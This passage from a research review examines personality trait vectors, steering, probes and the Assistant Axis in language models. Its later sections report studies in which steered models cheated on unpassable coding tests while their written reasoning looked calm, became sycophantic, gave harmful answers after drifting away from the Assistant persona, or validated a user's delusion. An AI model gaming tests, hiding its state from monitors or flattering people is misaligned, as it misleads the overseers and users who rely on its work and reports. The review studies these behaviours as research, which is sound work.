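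| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

Steering downward with the dependable and calm vectors lowers the scores by about 25 and 41 points, so both vectors can affect the behaviour, although steering upward shows little effect. Steering upward with the self-interested vector also fails to raise its score much, even though it starts low and has plenty of room to rise. *PERSONA* attributes this to safety training, but a poor vector could produce the same result.

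The same asymmetry appears in *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, which steered three models on eight styles of thinking from Carl Jung's theory of personality types. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the questionnaire score for one style, extraverted feeling, was 81.6 without steering. Steering could raise it only to 92.4 but could lower it to 39.7. No score in any of the three models rose by more than 10.8 points.

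*Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) found that openness was close to its maximum before steering, which left little room for an increase. A ceiling like this doesn't explain why Zhang and colleagues' sparse feature barely raised openness, because a persona prompt raised it much more in the same scenarios.

Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their study has no random vectors or vectors computed from shuffled labels, which also weakens their results for steerable traits. This matters most for traits where a general disturbance could produce the same behaviour. Hallucination was among the five most steerable traits in Qwen3-8B, but a strong push in any direction might well make a model invent more facts. The clinician traits have better outside support. A psychologist who hadn't seen the results judged which of the 17 were desirable, and the judgements matched the split between natural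 and other traits for 16 of them.

### Adding and subtracting trait vectors

If trait vectors act independently, combining two should combine their effects. *PERSONA* tested this by adding the vectors for outgoing and compassionate, which raised both extraversion and agreeableness. Subtracting the compassionate vector from the outgoing one kept extraversion high and lowered agreeableness. Subtracting the solitary vector from the outgoing one raised extraversion more than the outgoing vector did alone.

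The last result is a weak test of vector arithmetic. The outgoing and solitary vectors point in nearly opposite directions, so subtracting one from the other is much like doubling the strength. The first two results are more informative, but their validation relies on a questionnaire. The researchers turned the 44 items of the BFI into scenarios and had GPT-4.1-mini score the replies. This is better than asking the model to rate itself, but the scenarios come from statements written to express the same five traits, and a single model scored all the replies.

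*PERSONA* describes its vectors as approximately orthogonal (perpendicular) and argues that their combinations are predictable. Zeng and colleagues found much less regularity when they tested all 171 pairs of their 19 generic traits in Qwen3-8B. They added both vectors at full strength and compared each trait's score with the highest score it had reached alone. In 64 pairs, both traits scored at least 50 and neither lost more than 20 points. In 67 pairs, one trait remained strong while the other lost more than 20 points, and in 40 pairs, both lost more than 20 points.

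All 40 of those failures came from the 120 pairs in which both traits were steerable. In the 48 pairs with one natural and one steerable trait, 26 combined well and 22 ended with one trait dominating. The three pairs of natural traits all combined well. Conflict between traits could explain the failures, but adding two vectors also makes a larger change to the activations. The single vectors were already at their maximum strength, and the sum of two equally long, perpendicular vectors is about 1.4 times as long as either. Pairing each trait vector with a random one would show how much of the loss comes from the larger change.

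Researchers have tried to reduce interference by making the vectors perpendicular before adding them. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* does this because simple addition failed to control several traits at once. According to *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026), if two vectors overlap, adding both pushes the model too far in the direction they share, and adding one while subtracting the other pushes it too little. The paper reports that removing the overlap solves this problem.

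However, removing the overlap between the directions doesn't make the traits independent. When Bhandari and colleagues made the directions in Llama 3 perpendicular to one another, openness was one of the traits that remained entangled with others. Averaged over the five steered traits, the largest unintended change fell only from 3.1 to 2.9 on the judge's five-point scale, while the intended change stayed at 3.1. In a Mistral model of the same size, the largest unintended change fell from 2.6 to 2.2.

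Replies were also less fluent with the altered directions. Those steered towards extraversion scored 3.8, compared with 4.9 in the team's earlier study, and those steered away from it scored 3.6, compared with 4.3.

Perpendicular directions can have related effects. In the invented model, the second and third entries are perpendicular, but raising either makes the reply warmer because later layers add the two together. The angle between two vectors is measured at the layer where researchers add them, but their effect on the text depends on everything the later layers do. Perpendicular vectors may therefore make two traits easier to set together, as the studies that recommend them claim, even though each vector still affects other traits.

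### Moving the answers without moving the choices

Much of the evidence for trait vectors comes from questionnaires, so it matters whether a vector that changes a model's answers also changes its behaviour. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues tested this for risk-taking. They measured behaviour with the Columbia Card Task and a similar game in which each pump of a balloon earns more but may burst it. They measured self-reports with the BFI and a questionnaire about risky activities. They calculated the results from the probabilities of the answer tokens, so random sampling did not affect them.

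They built vectors from four kinds of material: descriptions of risk-taking people, Big Five profiles typical of such people, direct instructions for the games, and the model's own choices. For the last, they compared activations from card games where the model was inclined to turn over many cards with activations from games where it was inclined to turn over few.

The vectors from personality descriptions, both risk-specific and Big Five, passed the comparison with random vectors in 31 of 40 tests on questionnaires and in none of 40 on the games. Raising the strength to eight times the usual level didn't change this. The vectors from the model's own choices passed all 16 tests on the games, with a median effect of 42 times the standard deviation of the random effects, but had little influence on the questionnaires.

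This is strong evidence against treating a change in questionnaire scores as a change in behaviour. The result is less surprising for the Big Five profiles, because these traits also predict people's choices in economic games only weakly. But descriptions of someone who loves risk should have affected the model's choices more if a single disposition were behind both its answers and its choices. The behavioural vectors don't reveal a general disposition either, since only 7% of their effect remained when the researchers tried them on the other game.

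The vectors from instructions passed 11 of 16 tests on the games and 24 of 32 on the questionnaires. But an instruction such as "Flip as many cards as possible" also favours large numbers. Kocielnik and colleagues computed twelve directions for such shortcuts, including quantity words and answer formats, and subtracted them from the vectors. Only 32% of the effect on the games remained, compared with 74% for the vectors from the model's own choices.

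The researchers also combined a vector that changed a model's choices in the games with one that changed its questionnaire answers, reversing the sign of the second. Depending on the model, 69% to 89% of these combinations moved reported and actual risk-taking in opposite directions, so a model could describe itself as more cautious while taking more risks.

The researchers also tested whether the shortcut directions were necessary for the effect. Instead of subtracting these directions from the vectors, they removed them from the model's activations at every layer and token. Steering then had almost no effect on the questionnaire answers, while removing the same number of random directions left the effect intact. This doesn't prove that the effect depends on the shortcuts, because the removal also changed the model's answers without any steering. It may simply have damaged the model's ability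 to choose a number on a scale.

### Different vectors with the same effect

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) argues that even a vector that passes every control may not be the model's own representation of a trait. A vector is non-identifiable if it can't be told apart from other vectors by its effects on the output.

The argument starts from the approximate effect of a small push:

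change in output scores ≈ α J v

The matrix J lists how strongly each output score responds to a small change in each entry of the activation. Suppose some other vector v₀ has no effect, so J v₀ = 0. Then J(v + v₀) = J v, so v and v + v₀ change the output in the same way. The same is true if v₀ is replaced by any multiple of it, so infinitely many vectors have the same effect as v.

In the invented model, the only output is warmth, and J is (0, 1, 1). The vector v = (0, 2, 0) raises warmth by 2. The vector v₀ = (0, −2, 2) has no effect because its entries cancel out when later layers add them. The sum v + v₀ = (0, 0, 2) also raises warmth by 2 but is perpendicular to v. Adding (6, 0, 0) to v gives (6, 2, 0), which has the same effect as v, although most of its length is in the first entry, which does not affect warmth. A researcher who observed only the replies could not tell which of these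 vectors the model normally uses to make a reply warm.

Only experiments can show whether real models have many such vectors. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated that the activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model vary noticeably along at most 63 of 4,096 dimensions, and treated the rest as having no effect on the output. But they used only 200 prompts, which can reveal at most 199 dimensions if each provides one activation. A dimension along which activations vary little could also have a large effect when changed, and they acknowledge that they didn't verify the link between variation and effect on the output.

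Their main experiment covered five traits, including politeness and agreeableness, in the Llama model and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. They added a random perpendicular vector to each steering vector and used classifiers to score the resulting text. With ten random vectors per trait, the scores changed by an average of only 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. Vectors computed by two methods also gave similar scores, although their cosine similarities ranged from −0.54 to 0.32. Similar scores are informative only where the vectors had a clear effect, since two vectors with no effect would also produce similar scores.

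The outputs differed substantially. In Qwen, steering for formality moved the scores of the possible next tokens by a distance of 43.7, and adding a perpendicular vector moved them by another 40.9. For truthfulness, the perpendicular vector had a larger effect than steering did. The experiment therefore supports the claim that many vectors can produce the same trait score while changing other aspects of the text, which is weaker than the claim in the mathematical argument.

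Kocielnik and colleagues' study of risk-taking gives more direct evidence that a behaviour can have several separate controls. Vectors derived from instructions and vectors derived from the model's own choices both increased risk-taking in the games. After the researchers removed what the two kinds of vector had in common, each kept about 92% of its effect.

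## The default character: scores, origins in training and drift

Most people who use a chat model never ask for a persona, so they meet its default character rather than one produced by persona prompts or steering. Researchers have tried to score this character from the model's activations, find out when in training its traits appear, and measure how far it drifts during a conversation.

### Placing the default between two requested extremes

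Questionnaire scores for the default character change with the wording and order of the questions. In *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026) try to avoid this problem with Persona-Vector Neutrality Interpolation (PVNI), which locates a model's ordinary activations between those it produces when asked to play two extremes of a trait.

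To score extraversion, for example, they have the model answer the same questions under three prompts: one that asks for outgoing behaviour, one that asks for reserved behaviour and a neutral one. They average the activations over the replies to each prompt, which gives h⁺, h⁻ and h⁰. An LLM judge rates the outgoing and the reserved replies from 0 to 100, with averages s⁺ and s⁻, but the neutral replies get no rating. Their place on the scale comes from a projection:

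c = [(h⁰ − h⁻) · (h⁺ − h⁻)] / [(h⁺ − h⁻) · (h⁺ − h⁻)]

score = s⁻ + c (s⁺ − s⁻)

The coefficient c is 0 if the neutral activation is level with the reserved extreme and 1 if it is level with the outgoing extreme. PVNI sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1.

Suppose activations have two entries, with h⁻ at (0, 0), h⁺ at (10, 0) and h⁰ at (6, 8). The numerator is 6 × 10 + 8 × 0 = 60 and the denominator is 100, so c is 0.6. If the judge gave the reserved replies 20 and the outgoing ones 90, the default character scores 20 + 0.6 × (90 − 20) = 62.

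Ma and colleagues tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, repeating each measurement with ten sets of prompts. The table shows Llama 3 8B's average scores when they varied the questions, with standard deviations in brackets. The direct judging column shows the judge's ratings of open-ended replies.

| Trait | 50-item questionnaire | 120-item questionnaire | Direct judging | PVNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
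| Openness | 72.5 (5.8) | 86.0 (3.4) | 96.2 (1.9) | 94.1 (0.7) |
| Conscientiousness | 62.5 (6.9) | 77.7 (5.2) | 97.7 (1.9) | 86.6 (0.5) |
| Extraversion | 57.5 (9.8) | 74.0 (7.1) | 39.3 (4.4) | 51.0 (1.3) |
| Agreeableness | 77.5 (5.1) | 85.4 (2.2) | 95.3 (0.5) | 95.8 (0.4) |
| Neuroticism | 42.5 (10.4) | 30.6 (8.9) | 12.1 (3.1) | 32.1 (1.1) |

PVNI varied least for every trait and model. Its advantage over direct judging was negligible in some cases (standard deviations of 0.68 versus 0.69 for agreeableness in Qwen 2.5) and large in others (2.5 versus 15.3 for extraversion in the same model). Some advantage is likely because all three prompts use the same questions. A question that makes every reply more sociable shifts all three averages, and much of the shift cancels in the subtraction.

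But a stable score isn't necessarily valid, since a method that gave every model a 50 would be perfectly stable and uninformative. The methods in the table also disagree, most obviously about neuroticism, where direct judging gives 12 and PVNI gives 32. This may be because PVNI assumes a linear relation between activations and ratings. If the judge gives about 10 to both exaggeratedly calm replies and ordinary ones, but the ordinary activation lies a quarter of the way from the calm extreme to an anxious extreme rated 90, PVNI gives the ordinary replies a 30 instead of a 10. Human ratings of the ordinary replies could show whether 12 or 32 is more accurate, but Ma and colleagues leave that calibration to future work.

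Another problem is that the end points depend on how well a model acts. In the worked example, a model that plays an outgoing character less convincingly might get 70 instead of 90 for the outgoing replies. With the same coefficient of 0.6, its default score drops from 62 to 50, even though its default behaviour is the same. Two models' PVNI scores can therefore differ because one model acts better than the other. Ma and colleagues criticise questionnaires for confusing performed personas with a model's own dispositions, but they use performed personas to set both ends of their own scale.

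The projection also discards any variation that isn't along the line between the extremes. The neutral activation in the example is 8 units from that line, nearly as far as the extremes are from each other, but an activation at (6, 0) would get the same score. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and that the absolute values can reflect the judge's preferences. Their theorems about how trait vectors combine assume that scores change almost linearly with small shifts in the activations, so they can't justify that assumption.

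PVNI is probably most useful for comparing a model with itself. If researchers keep the two extremes fixed and measure the neutral activation before and after further training, the model's acting ability no longer affects the comparison, and the low noise becomes useful.

### When trait directions appear in training

Scores describe the finished model's character but don't explain its origin. Marks and colleagues described the Assistant as one character selected from many that a model learns to simulate, which implies that trait directions should exist before post-training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues looked for these directions in 17 checkpoints, or saved copies, from the pre-training of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3. At each checkpoint, they tried to extract vectors for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) and used them to steer that checkpoint.

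The first usable vectors came from a checkpoint 0.22% of the way through pre-training. Before that, the model couldn't write text that was coherent and expressed the trait, so there was nothing to average. The true onset may be earlier, and it differed between traits. The evil vector had reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while humour could barely be steered even at the end of pre-training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that malice is common and simple in online text, whereas a joke takes skills that the model was still acquiring.

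How well a model expressed a trait when prompted was a poor predictor of how well the trait's vector steered. Some checkpoints rarely produced a convincing evil reply, but the few replies that passed the filter gave a vector that steered as strongly as those from later checkpoints. A direction can apparently exist well before the model is fluent enough to express the trait reliably.

The researchers then took vectors from the pre-training checkpoints and added them to the finished chat model. Even vectors from very early checkpoints raised the trait scores, and those from later checkpoints generally raised them more. They conclude that post-training inherits trait directions and only adjusts how strongly the model expresses them.

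The first half of that conclusion is well supported, but the direction itself changed a great deal. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the vectors for the same trait at the end of pre-training, which is far above chance but leaves most of the vector different. The content of the replies also changed. By GPT-4o's classification of motives, sadism became more common in the evil replies early in training. Among the sycophantic replies, fewer and fewer avoided the issue by being indirect.

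A single checkpoint also has more than one direction for evil. The standard prompts described a character and asked what he would do. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also extracted vectors from dialogues and short stories, and any two of the three vectors had a similarity below 0.5. The vectors still worked across formats. From a baseline of 1 to 2 on a scale from 0 to 100, the vector from descriptions raised the evil score by 11 points in descriptions, 22 in dialogues and 7 in stories. The weakest combination, the dialogue vector applied to stories, raised the score by 4 points, which was not statistically significant. Using a different LLM judge produced almost the same vectors, with similarities of at least 0.93 for the standard prompts, so the differences come from the kind of text, not the judge.

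These results fit Venkatesh and Kurapath's argument that many vectors can have the same effect on a trait score. An early vector that still works in the finished model may share an effect with the model's later representation but differ from it. Successful transfer therefore shows that something useful survived post-training, but not that one direction persisted unchanged.

The replication used Apertus-8B, a multilingual model whose earliest available checkpoint is 1.4% of the way through pre-training. Vectors already existed at that checkpoint, and most of them worked in the chat version. Evil was an exception, as vectors extracted before 13 trillion of the model's about 15 trillion training tokens had almost no effect on the chat model. For this trait, the claim that early directions survive post-training holds for only one of the two models.

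### What post-training does to the default

OLMo-3's developers released a copy of the model after each of three stages of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate example replies. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then raises the probability of the preferred reply in a pair relative to the other. The last stage is reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

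Supervised fine-tuning weakened steering only for impoliteness, presumably because the example replies are polite. Steering towards evil and sycophancy became much less effective after DPO and only slightly less effective again after the final stage. In the finished Apertus chat model, steering lost less of its effect overall, although that model was also trained on preference data. The large drop after DPO may therefore depend on OLMo-3's particular data and training recipe.

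This suppression is a change in how strongly a model responds to steering. It is weak evidence of the character's usual level of the trait, which for evil was already near zero. To see whether post-training changes that default level, researchers need to measure activations without steering before and after post-training.

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic derived vectors for 171 emotions from the activations of the company's commercial model Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each emotion, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about characters who felt it. The vector for an emotion is the average activation over its stories minus the average over all emotions. The researchers then removed from the vectors the main directions in which activations varied across a large set of emotionally neutral texts.

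The readings come from the model's activations at the colon after the word "Assistant", just before the model begins its reply. In a test with eight prompts, these readings correlated at 0.87 with readings from the reply itself, compared with 0.59 for readings from the end of the user's message. Readings at the colon therefore predict the reply's tone and don't simply copy the user's mood.

Post-training raised the model's readings for brooding, reflective, vulnerable, gloomy and sad, and lowered those for playful, exuberant, enthusiastic, spiteful and obstinate. Its replies changed accordingly. When told that it was basically perfect, the model before post-training wrote that it was flattered, while the finished model called the claim inaccurate and added that such praise "makes me a bit uncomfortable".

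Post-training's effect on the model's emotion readings looks more like a change of temperament, even though an emotion is a state and not a trait. Sofroniew and colleagues measured how post-training changed the readings for 171 emotions on neutral and emotionally charged questions, and the two sets of changes correlated at 0.90. A shift this consistent across both kinds of question is close to what psychologists mean by a trait. Most of the earlier profile also survived, with readings before and after post-training correlating at 0.83 on neutral questions and 0.67 on charged ones. The comparison assumes that each emotion vector means the same thing in both versions of the model. The matching change in the replies makes that plausible, though the researchers quote only a few replies.

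### The default at the edge of 275 roles

These readings place the default character on scales for separate traits and emotions, while Lu and colleagues examined where it lies among whole characters. They had each model play 275 roles, from reviewer and tutor to ghost and pirate, and averaged its activations over the replies for each role. An LLM judge separated replies that fully adopted the role from those in which the model still identified itself as an AI. The two kinds were averaged separately, so a role could produce two averages. The researchers then applied principal component analysis to the resulting 377 to 463 averages per model.

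The first component had roles such as bards, ghosts and wanderers at one end and reviewers, analysts and consultants at the other. It was much the same in all three models, with correlations above 0.92 between the roles' positions in different models. Later components were less similar across models and harder to name.

Lu and colleagues projected the default's average activation onto each component and rescaled the result so that the roles ranged from 0 to 1. The default was 0.03 from one end on the first component, but between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end on the next nine. They computed the components without the default, so the method did not guarantee its extreme position on the first.

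The first component depends on the choice of roles, however, because it is the largest difference within a list that Lu and colleagues drew up with the help of another language model. Many of the roles on that list are fantastical beings. The comparison also includes both full and partial performances, so part of the component may reflect how completely a model abandons its usual voice. But ordinary professions such as consultant are also roles, and they fall at the same end as the default character, which suggests that the component measures more than whether a model is playing a role.

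For the rest of the study, Lu and colleagues used a simpler direction, the default's average activation minus the average over all fully played roles. They call it the Assistant Axis. It is similar to the first component, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model.

Repeating the analysis with 240 traits gives some idea of the default's personality. The default's end of the first component included conscientious, methodical and calm, and the opposite end included flippant, mercurial and bitter. Gemma's default activation was closest to calm and methodical, Qwen's to pensive and educational, and Llama's to strategic and patient. These results measure similarity to traits the models were prompted to perform, so they depend on acting, as PVNI does, but they agree with the steering studies in which dependable and helpful traits were already high.

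Across 18,777 ordinary chat replies, all the components from the role analysis together accounted for only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in activations, depending on the model. Most of the rest probably reflects the subject and grammar of the text. The Assistant Axis is one direction in the space these components span, so a reply's position on it is a very partial description of the reply.

The axis also seems to exist before post-training creates the Assistant. When Lu and colleagues ran the chat model's replies through Gemma's base version, which has no post-training, the components were nearly identical to the chat model's. Anthropic, which supported the work through a research fellowship, also describes the axes before and after post-training as very similar. Some of this similarity is expected, because both versions processed the same text.

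A steering experiment provides better evidence. Researchers added the chat model's Assistant axis to the base versions of Gemma and Llama while these completed openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". Steering towards the Assistant end made the completions describe more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. Both models' self-descriptions included more agreeable traits, but Gemma's also became less extraverted and less neurotic, while Llama's became less open. The axis was therefore already linked to helpful people before chat training, but the other traits linked to it differed between the models. Developers who strengthen the Assistant could unintentionally make one model less extraverted and another less open.

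### Movement over a conversation

Lu and colleagues next ran the models without a system prompt and had three other AI models take turns playing the user, so that no single model's habits would decide the result. The conversations covered coding, writing, therapy-like exchanges and philosophical discussions about AI. Each type had 100 conversations of up to 15 turns, with five kinds of user and 20 topics for each kind.

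In coding and writing conversations, the models' activations moved only slightly and stayed within the usual range for the Assistant. In therapy-like and philosophical conversations, they moved far towards the other end of the axis. All three models showed this pattern with all three simulated users.

Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position on the axis depends more on the latest user message than on its previous position, although the word "drift" suggests that the model slips further by its own momentum. They turned 15,000 user messages into embeddings and fitted a regression to predict the model's position in its next reply. The message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the position had changed since the previous reply.

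That conclusion is reasonable, but the first figure may make the explanation look stronger than it is. The messages came from four very different kinds of conversation, so a regression that only distinguished coding questions from other messages would already predict the position fairly well. Predicting positions within the therapy-like conversations alone would be a harder test. The regression would also need to include both the previous position and the message, because the two are closely related in a long conversation.

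Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the models near the Assistant end. The models were furthest from it after users revealed something painful, demanded that the model describe its inner experience, or asked for writing in a particular voice. If the latest message mainly determines a model's position, the gradual movement in the averages comes largely from conversations becoming more personal or more probing as they go on. The default character would then be adapting to context rather than drifting on its own.

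Such a change is not necessarily a fault. Replies can move along the axis because they have become warmer, and someone who confides in a chat model may not want the tone of a consultant. It matters more whether the movement is associated with worse behaviour.

### How well position predicts behaviour

Lu and colleagues tested this in two-turn conversations. In the first turn, the model played one of the 275 roles and answered one of ten harmless questions, which gave 2,750 starting points along the axis. In the second turn, it received one of 440 harmful questions, such as how to carry out a ransomware attack. They then calculated how often the second reply was harmful for each starting point.

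The further a model was from the Assistant end of the axis in the first turn, the more harmful its second reply tended to be. The correlations were between 0.39 and 0.52 in the three models, so position accounted for about 15% to 27% of the variation in harmfulness. Models that started near the Assistant end very rarely gave harmful replies. When they started far from that end, the outcome depended on the role. The angel and demon roles were about equally distant from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. The axis measures how unlike the Assistant a character is, and many such characters aren't dangerous.

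All the starting points in this test were roles that the researchers had requested. The test therefore doesn't show that a model that moves the same distance along the axis during an emotional conversation, without being asked to play a role, is equally likely to cause harm. The correlations support using the axis as a warning sign, but not yet to predict how the default character will behave.

The evidence that models drift without being asked to consists of a few long conversations with simulated users. In one, a user became convinced that Qwen was conscious. Qwen was cautious at first, but later told the user, whose family was worried, "You're not losing touch with reality." In another, Llama failed to recognise that a user it had been comforting was in a mental health emergency. In both conversations, the model's readings on the axis had fallen before these replies.

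A falling reading could simply accompany a conversation that was going wrong for other reasons, so the researchers intervened. Their method, activation capping, leaves an activation alone unless its reading on the axis falls below a threshold τ:

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, scaled to a length of 1. If τ is 5 and the reading is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the reading is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v and raises the reading to 5. Lu and colleagues set the threshold τ near the default character's average reading and applied the formula in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and emotional intelligence hardly declined.

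When the researchers replayed the conversations with the same user messages and capping switched on, Qwen answered the questions about consciousness more cautiously, and Llama recognised the signs of distress and suggested contact with other people. Position on the axis therefore has some causal influence on how the default character behaves, as well as on how well the model plays a part. The size of that influence is unknown. The researchers chose the conversations as illustrations and had also used them to check that their capping settings worked. A real user would have reacted to the changed replies instead of repeating the original messages.

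Steering has a related effect on identity. When Qwen was prompted to act as an economist and then asked where it came from, it normally named the company that built it. Under moderate steering away from the Assistant end, it answered that it was born in São Paulo. Strong steering made Llama and Gemma write mystical, theatrical prose, whatever the role. Steering a model away from the Assistant evidently gives it some other character rather than making it neutral.

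None of the three models was among the most capable available, and none was running as a reasoning model. Lu and colleagues had disabled Qwen's reasoning mode. It is an open question whether long chains of reasoning make the default character more stable or more likely to drift.

### Readings from production models

Companies can take the same kind of readings from the models they sell. Besides OpenAI's work on the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o, the most detailed public example is Sofroniew and colleagues' study of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its results complicate the idea that a model has a default mood that a monitor could read at any moment.

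The emotion vectors in that study track the emotion relevant to the current text, whether it belongs to the user, a fictional character or the Assistant. Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a constant signal of a speaker's emotion, present even when the speaker was hiding it or talking about something else. They trained a probe on dialogues of these kinds to choose among 15 emotions. On new dialogues of the same kinds, it was right 39% to 83% of the time, compared with about 7% for guessing. On ordinary documents, however, it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. The model could still track a character's mood by attending to earlier tokens, which would leave no constant signal for a probe to find.

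Temporary readings can still affect behaviour. Sofroniew and colleagues gave the model programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. When they steered with the "desperate" vector, the model cheated in about 5% of attempts at the most negative strength and about 70% at the most positive. The "calm" vector had the opposite effect, reducing cheating from about 65% to 10%. In some runs steered with the "desperate" vector, the model cheated while its written reasoning stayed composed, so a judge reading only the text would have seen no sign of the emotion.

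The same study shows why developers can't simply strengthen a model's pleasant emotions. Steering the model towards happy, loving or calm made it more sycophantic, while steering it away from them made it harsher. In one example, a user believed that their paintings predicted disasters. With the loving vector added, the model told them this was "a profound gift". Warmth and flattery seem to share some mechanisms in this model.

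Anthropic has included similar readings in several of its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 examined emotion features during "answer thrashing", when the model kept switching between answers. The April card for Claude Mythos Preview applied emotion probes to questions about the model's own circumstances. According to *Emotion Probes*, an unofficial summary of the card, there were 450 questions and the readings were less negative than in earlier models. A companion summary, *White-Box Interpretability*, reports that positive emotions reduced deliberation and increased destructive actions, which is further evidence that positive readings don't guarantee careful behaviour.

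The readings also depend on how the question is asked. *Fable and Mythos*, a post on the blog thezvi, describes how the probes for the later Claude Mythos 5 showed more joy and tranquillity, and less sadness and fear, when a question began with a greeting from Anthropic's model welfare team. Questionnaire scores have the same weakness. Reading the activations removes the noise that comes from choosing an answer, but the activations still depend on the prompt, so a single reading describes the model in only one setting. To estimate a trait, researchers would have to average over many settings that resemble real use.

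Outsiders can't easily follow the readings from one model to the next. The card for Claude Opus 4.8 has a section on emotion activations, which the review *Opus 4.8 Part 2* discusses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, has no separate section on emotion probes. It assesses welfare mainly from interviews, the model's choices between tasks and the emotions the model expresses in text. It covers character traits in an audit of behaviour.

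In those interviews, Mythos 5.1 often said that it might be answering positively only because of its training. Internal readings could help check such answers, but they aren't independent evidence. In Sonnet 4.5, post-training changed both the readings and the replies, so agreement between them may show only that the same training shaped both.

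## What a correlate would and would not show about a model's personality

Suppose that researchers find a direction in a model's activations that predicts how warm its replies are, and that steering along it makes the replies warmer. To conclude from this that the model has a warm personality, they need four premises:

- Consistency: the model behaves warmly across many situations.
- Tracking: an internal state varies with the warmth of the behaviour.
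- Causation: the state helps to produce the behaviour.
- Ownership: the state belongs to the model, and not just to whatever character it is describing.

Probing and steering studies have produced a lot of evidence for tracking and causation but much less for consistency. Ownership is partly a philosophical question, because it depends on what a trait is and what "the model" refers to.

### Consistent behaviour

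Zhang and colleagues base their study on psychologist David Funder's framework, in which the meaning of an act depends on the person and the situation. A model that reassures someone before an exam may be showing warmth, while one that reassures someone about a reckless investment may only be avoiding disagreement. Counting reassuring phrases would treat both replies the same, so a test of consistency has to include situations where a warm reply would differ from a flattering one.

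Models' self-descriptions are more consistent than their behaviour. Han and colleagues found that instruction tuning made self-described traits more stable, coherent and socially desirable, but these traits rarely predicted the models' behaviour. A model's default character also shifts between coding and therapy-like conversations, so warmth in one setting is weak evidence of warmth in the other. Warmth in one setting may still be evidence of a narrower trait, such as patience with programmers.

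Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that psychologists also define personality by how people differ from one another in thinking, feeling and behaving. If every chat model were equally polite, politeness would be a consistent tendency of chat models but not part of any one model's personality, just as needing sleep isn't part of any one person's.

### A direction that responds to other people's warmth

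A direction that predicts a model's own warmth may also be active when the model reads about a kind nurse. Marks and colleagues cite sparse features for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm that are strongly active on text in which people show those traits. Adding these features to the activations makes the Assistant show the same traits. The trait directions in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* came from replies a model wrote in character, but they also gave partly accurate profiles of other characters from lines those characters spoke.

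This overlap doesn't rule out a link with the model's own behaviour. People presumably use much the same concept of kindness to recognise a kind nurse and to decide to be kind themselves. But it makes a high reading ambiguous, and researchers can resolve the ambiguity only by separating the two sources of warmth. For example, they could take readings just before the model's reply in a large collection of ordinary conversations, and sort them by the tone of the user and the tone of the reply. Here are some invented averages:

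| | Warm reply | Cold reply |
|---|---|---|
| Warm user | 9 | 5 |
| Cold user | 6 | 2 |

If the user's tone is held constant, the reading is 4 points higher before a warm reply than before a cold one. If the reply's tone is held constant, the reading is 3 points higher after a warm user than after a cold one. Warm users probably get warm replies most of the time, so a researcher who ignored the user's tone would mainly be comparing warm replies to warm users (9) with cold replies to cold users (2), and would attribute all 7 points to the model's own warmth.

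Even the 4 points describe a momentary state. A trait would have to be a tendency, produced by the model's parameters, for the reading to be high in many different conversations. Steering adds the state directly, so it doesn't show that the parameters tend to produce it.

The overlap between the features a model uses to describe others and those involved in its own behaviour may also look larger than it is. Marks and colleagues suspect that features reused from pre-training are easier to interpret than those learned from scratch in post-training. If so, researchers would mostly find concepts the model also applies to other people and overlook any specific to the Assistant. One study they cite found features specific to the post-trained model, though these made up under 1% of the total. Such features often relate to behaviour such as refusing a request or answering questions about the model's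 emotions.

### Traits as patterns and traits as causes

Psychologists disagree about whether a trait is a cause of behaviour or a summary of it, and the answer determines whether a correlate matters at all. Sühr and colleagues describe two statistical models that correspond to these positions. In a reflective model, the trait ξ causes each observed behaviour xᵢ:

xᵢ = νᵢ + λᵢ ξ + εᵢ

The loading λᵢ is the strength of the trait's effect on that behaviour, νᵢ is a constant and εᵢ is noise. In a formative model, the behaviours yᵢ make up the trait η:

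η = τ + Σ γᵢ yᵢ + δ

Here γᵢ is the weight of each behaviour, τ is a constant and δ is whatever the behaviours leave unexplained.

If warmth is a summary of reassuring people, offering help and being willing to compromise, then a model that does these things when the situation calls for them is warm. Finding a direction in its activations would add nothing to that judgement. We judge our friends' kindness without examining their brains. A model whose warmth came from many unrelated mechanisms would be just as warm as one with a single warmth direction. A correlate could still help predict behaviour in untested situations, as when the toxic persona feature became more active before GPT-4o's misbehaviour appeared. But we would have to check the prediction against the model's later behaviour.

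The correlate matters much more if a trait is an inner cause. Allport saw traits this way, according to Zhang and colleagues. Sühr and colleagues likewise adopt a definition under which a test is valid only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores.

Steering can test for a common cause, because changing the cause should change all of its effects. If the loadings are 0.8 for reassurance, 0.6 for help and 0.5 for compromise, raising ξ by 1 should raise the three behaviours by those amounts. If steering increases only the reassuring phrases, it has changed a cause of one behaviour and not of warmth in general. Similarly, in Kocielnik and colleagues' experiments on risk-taking, vectors that worked in one game had little effect in the other. This is good evidence against a single inner cause of risk-taking in their four models, although each model could still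 have a stable pattern of cautious or risky choices.

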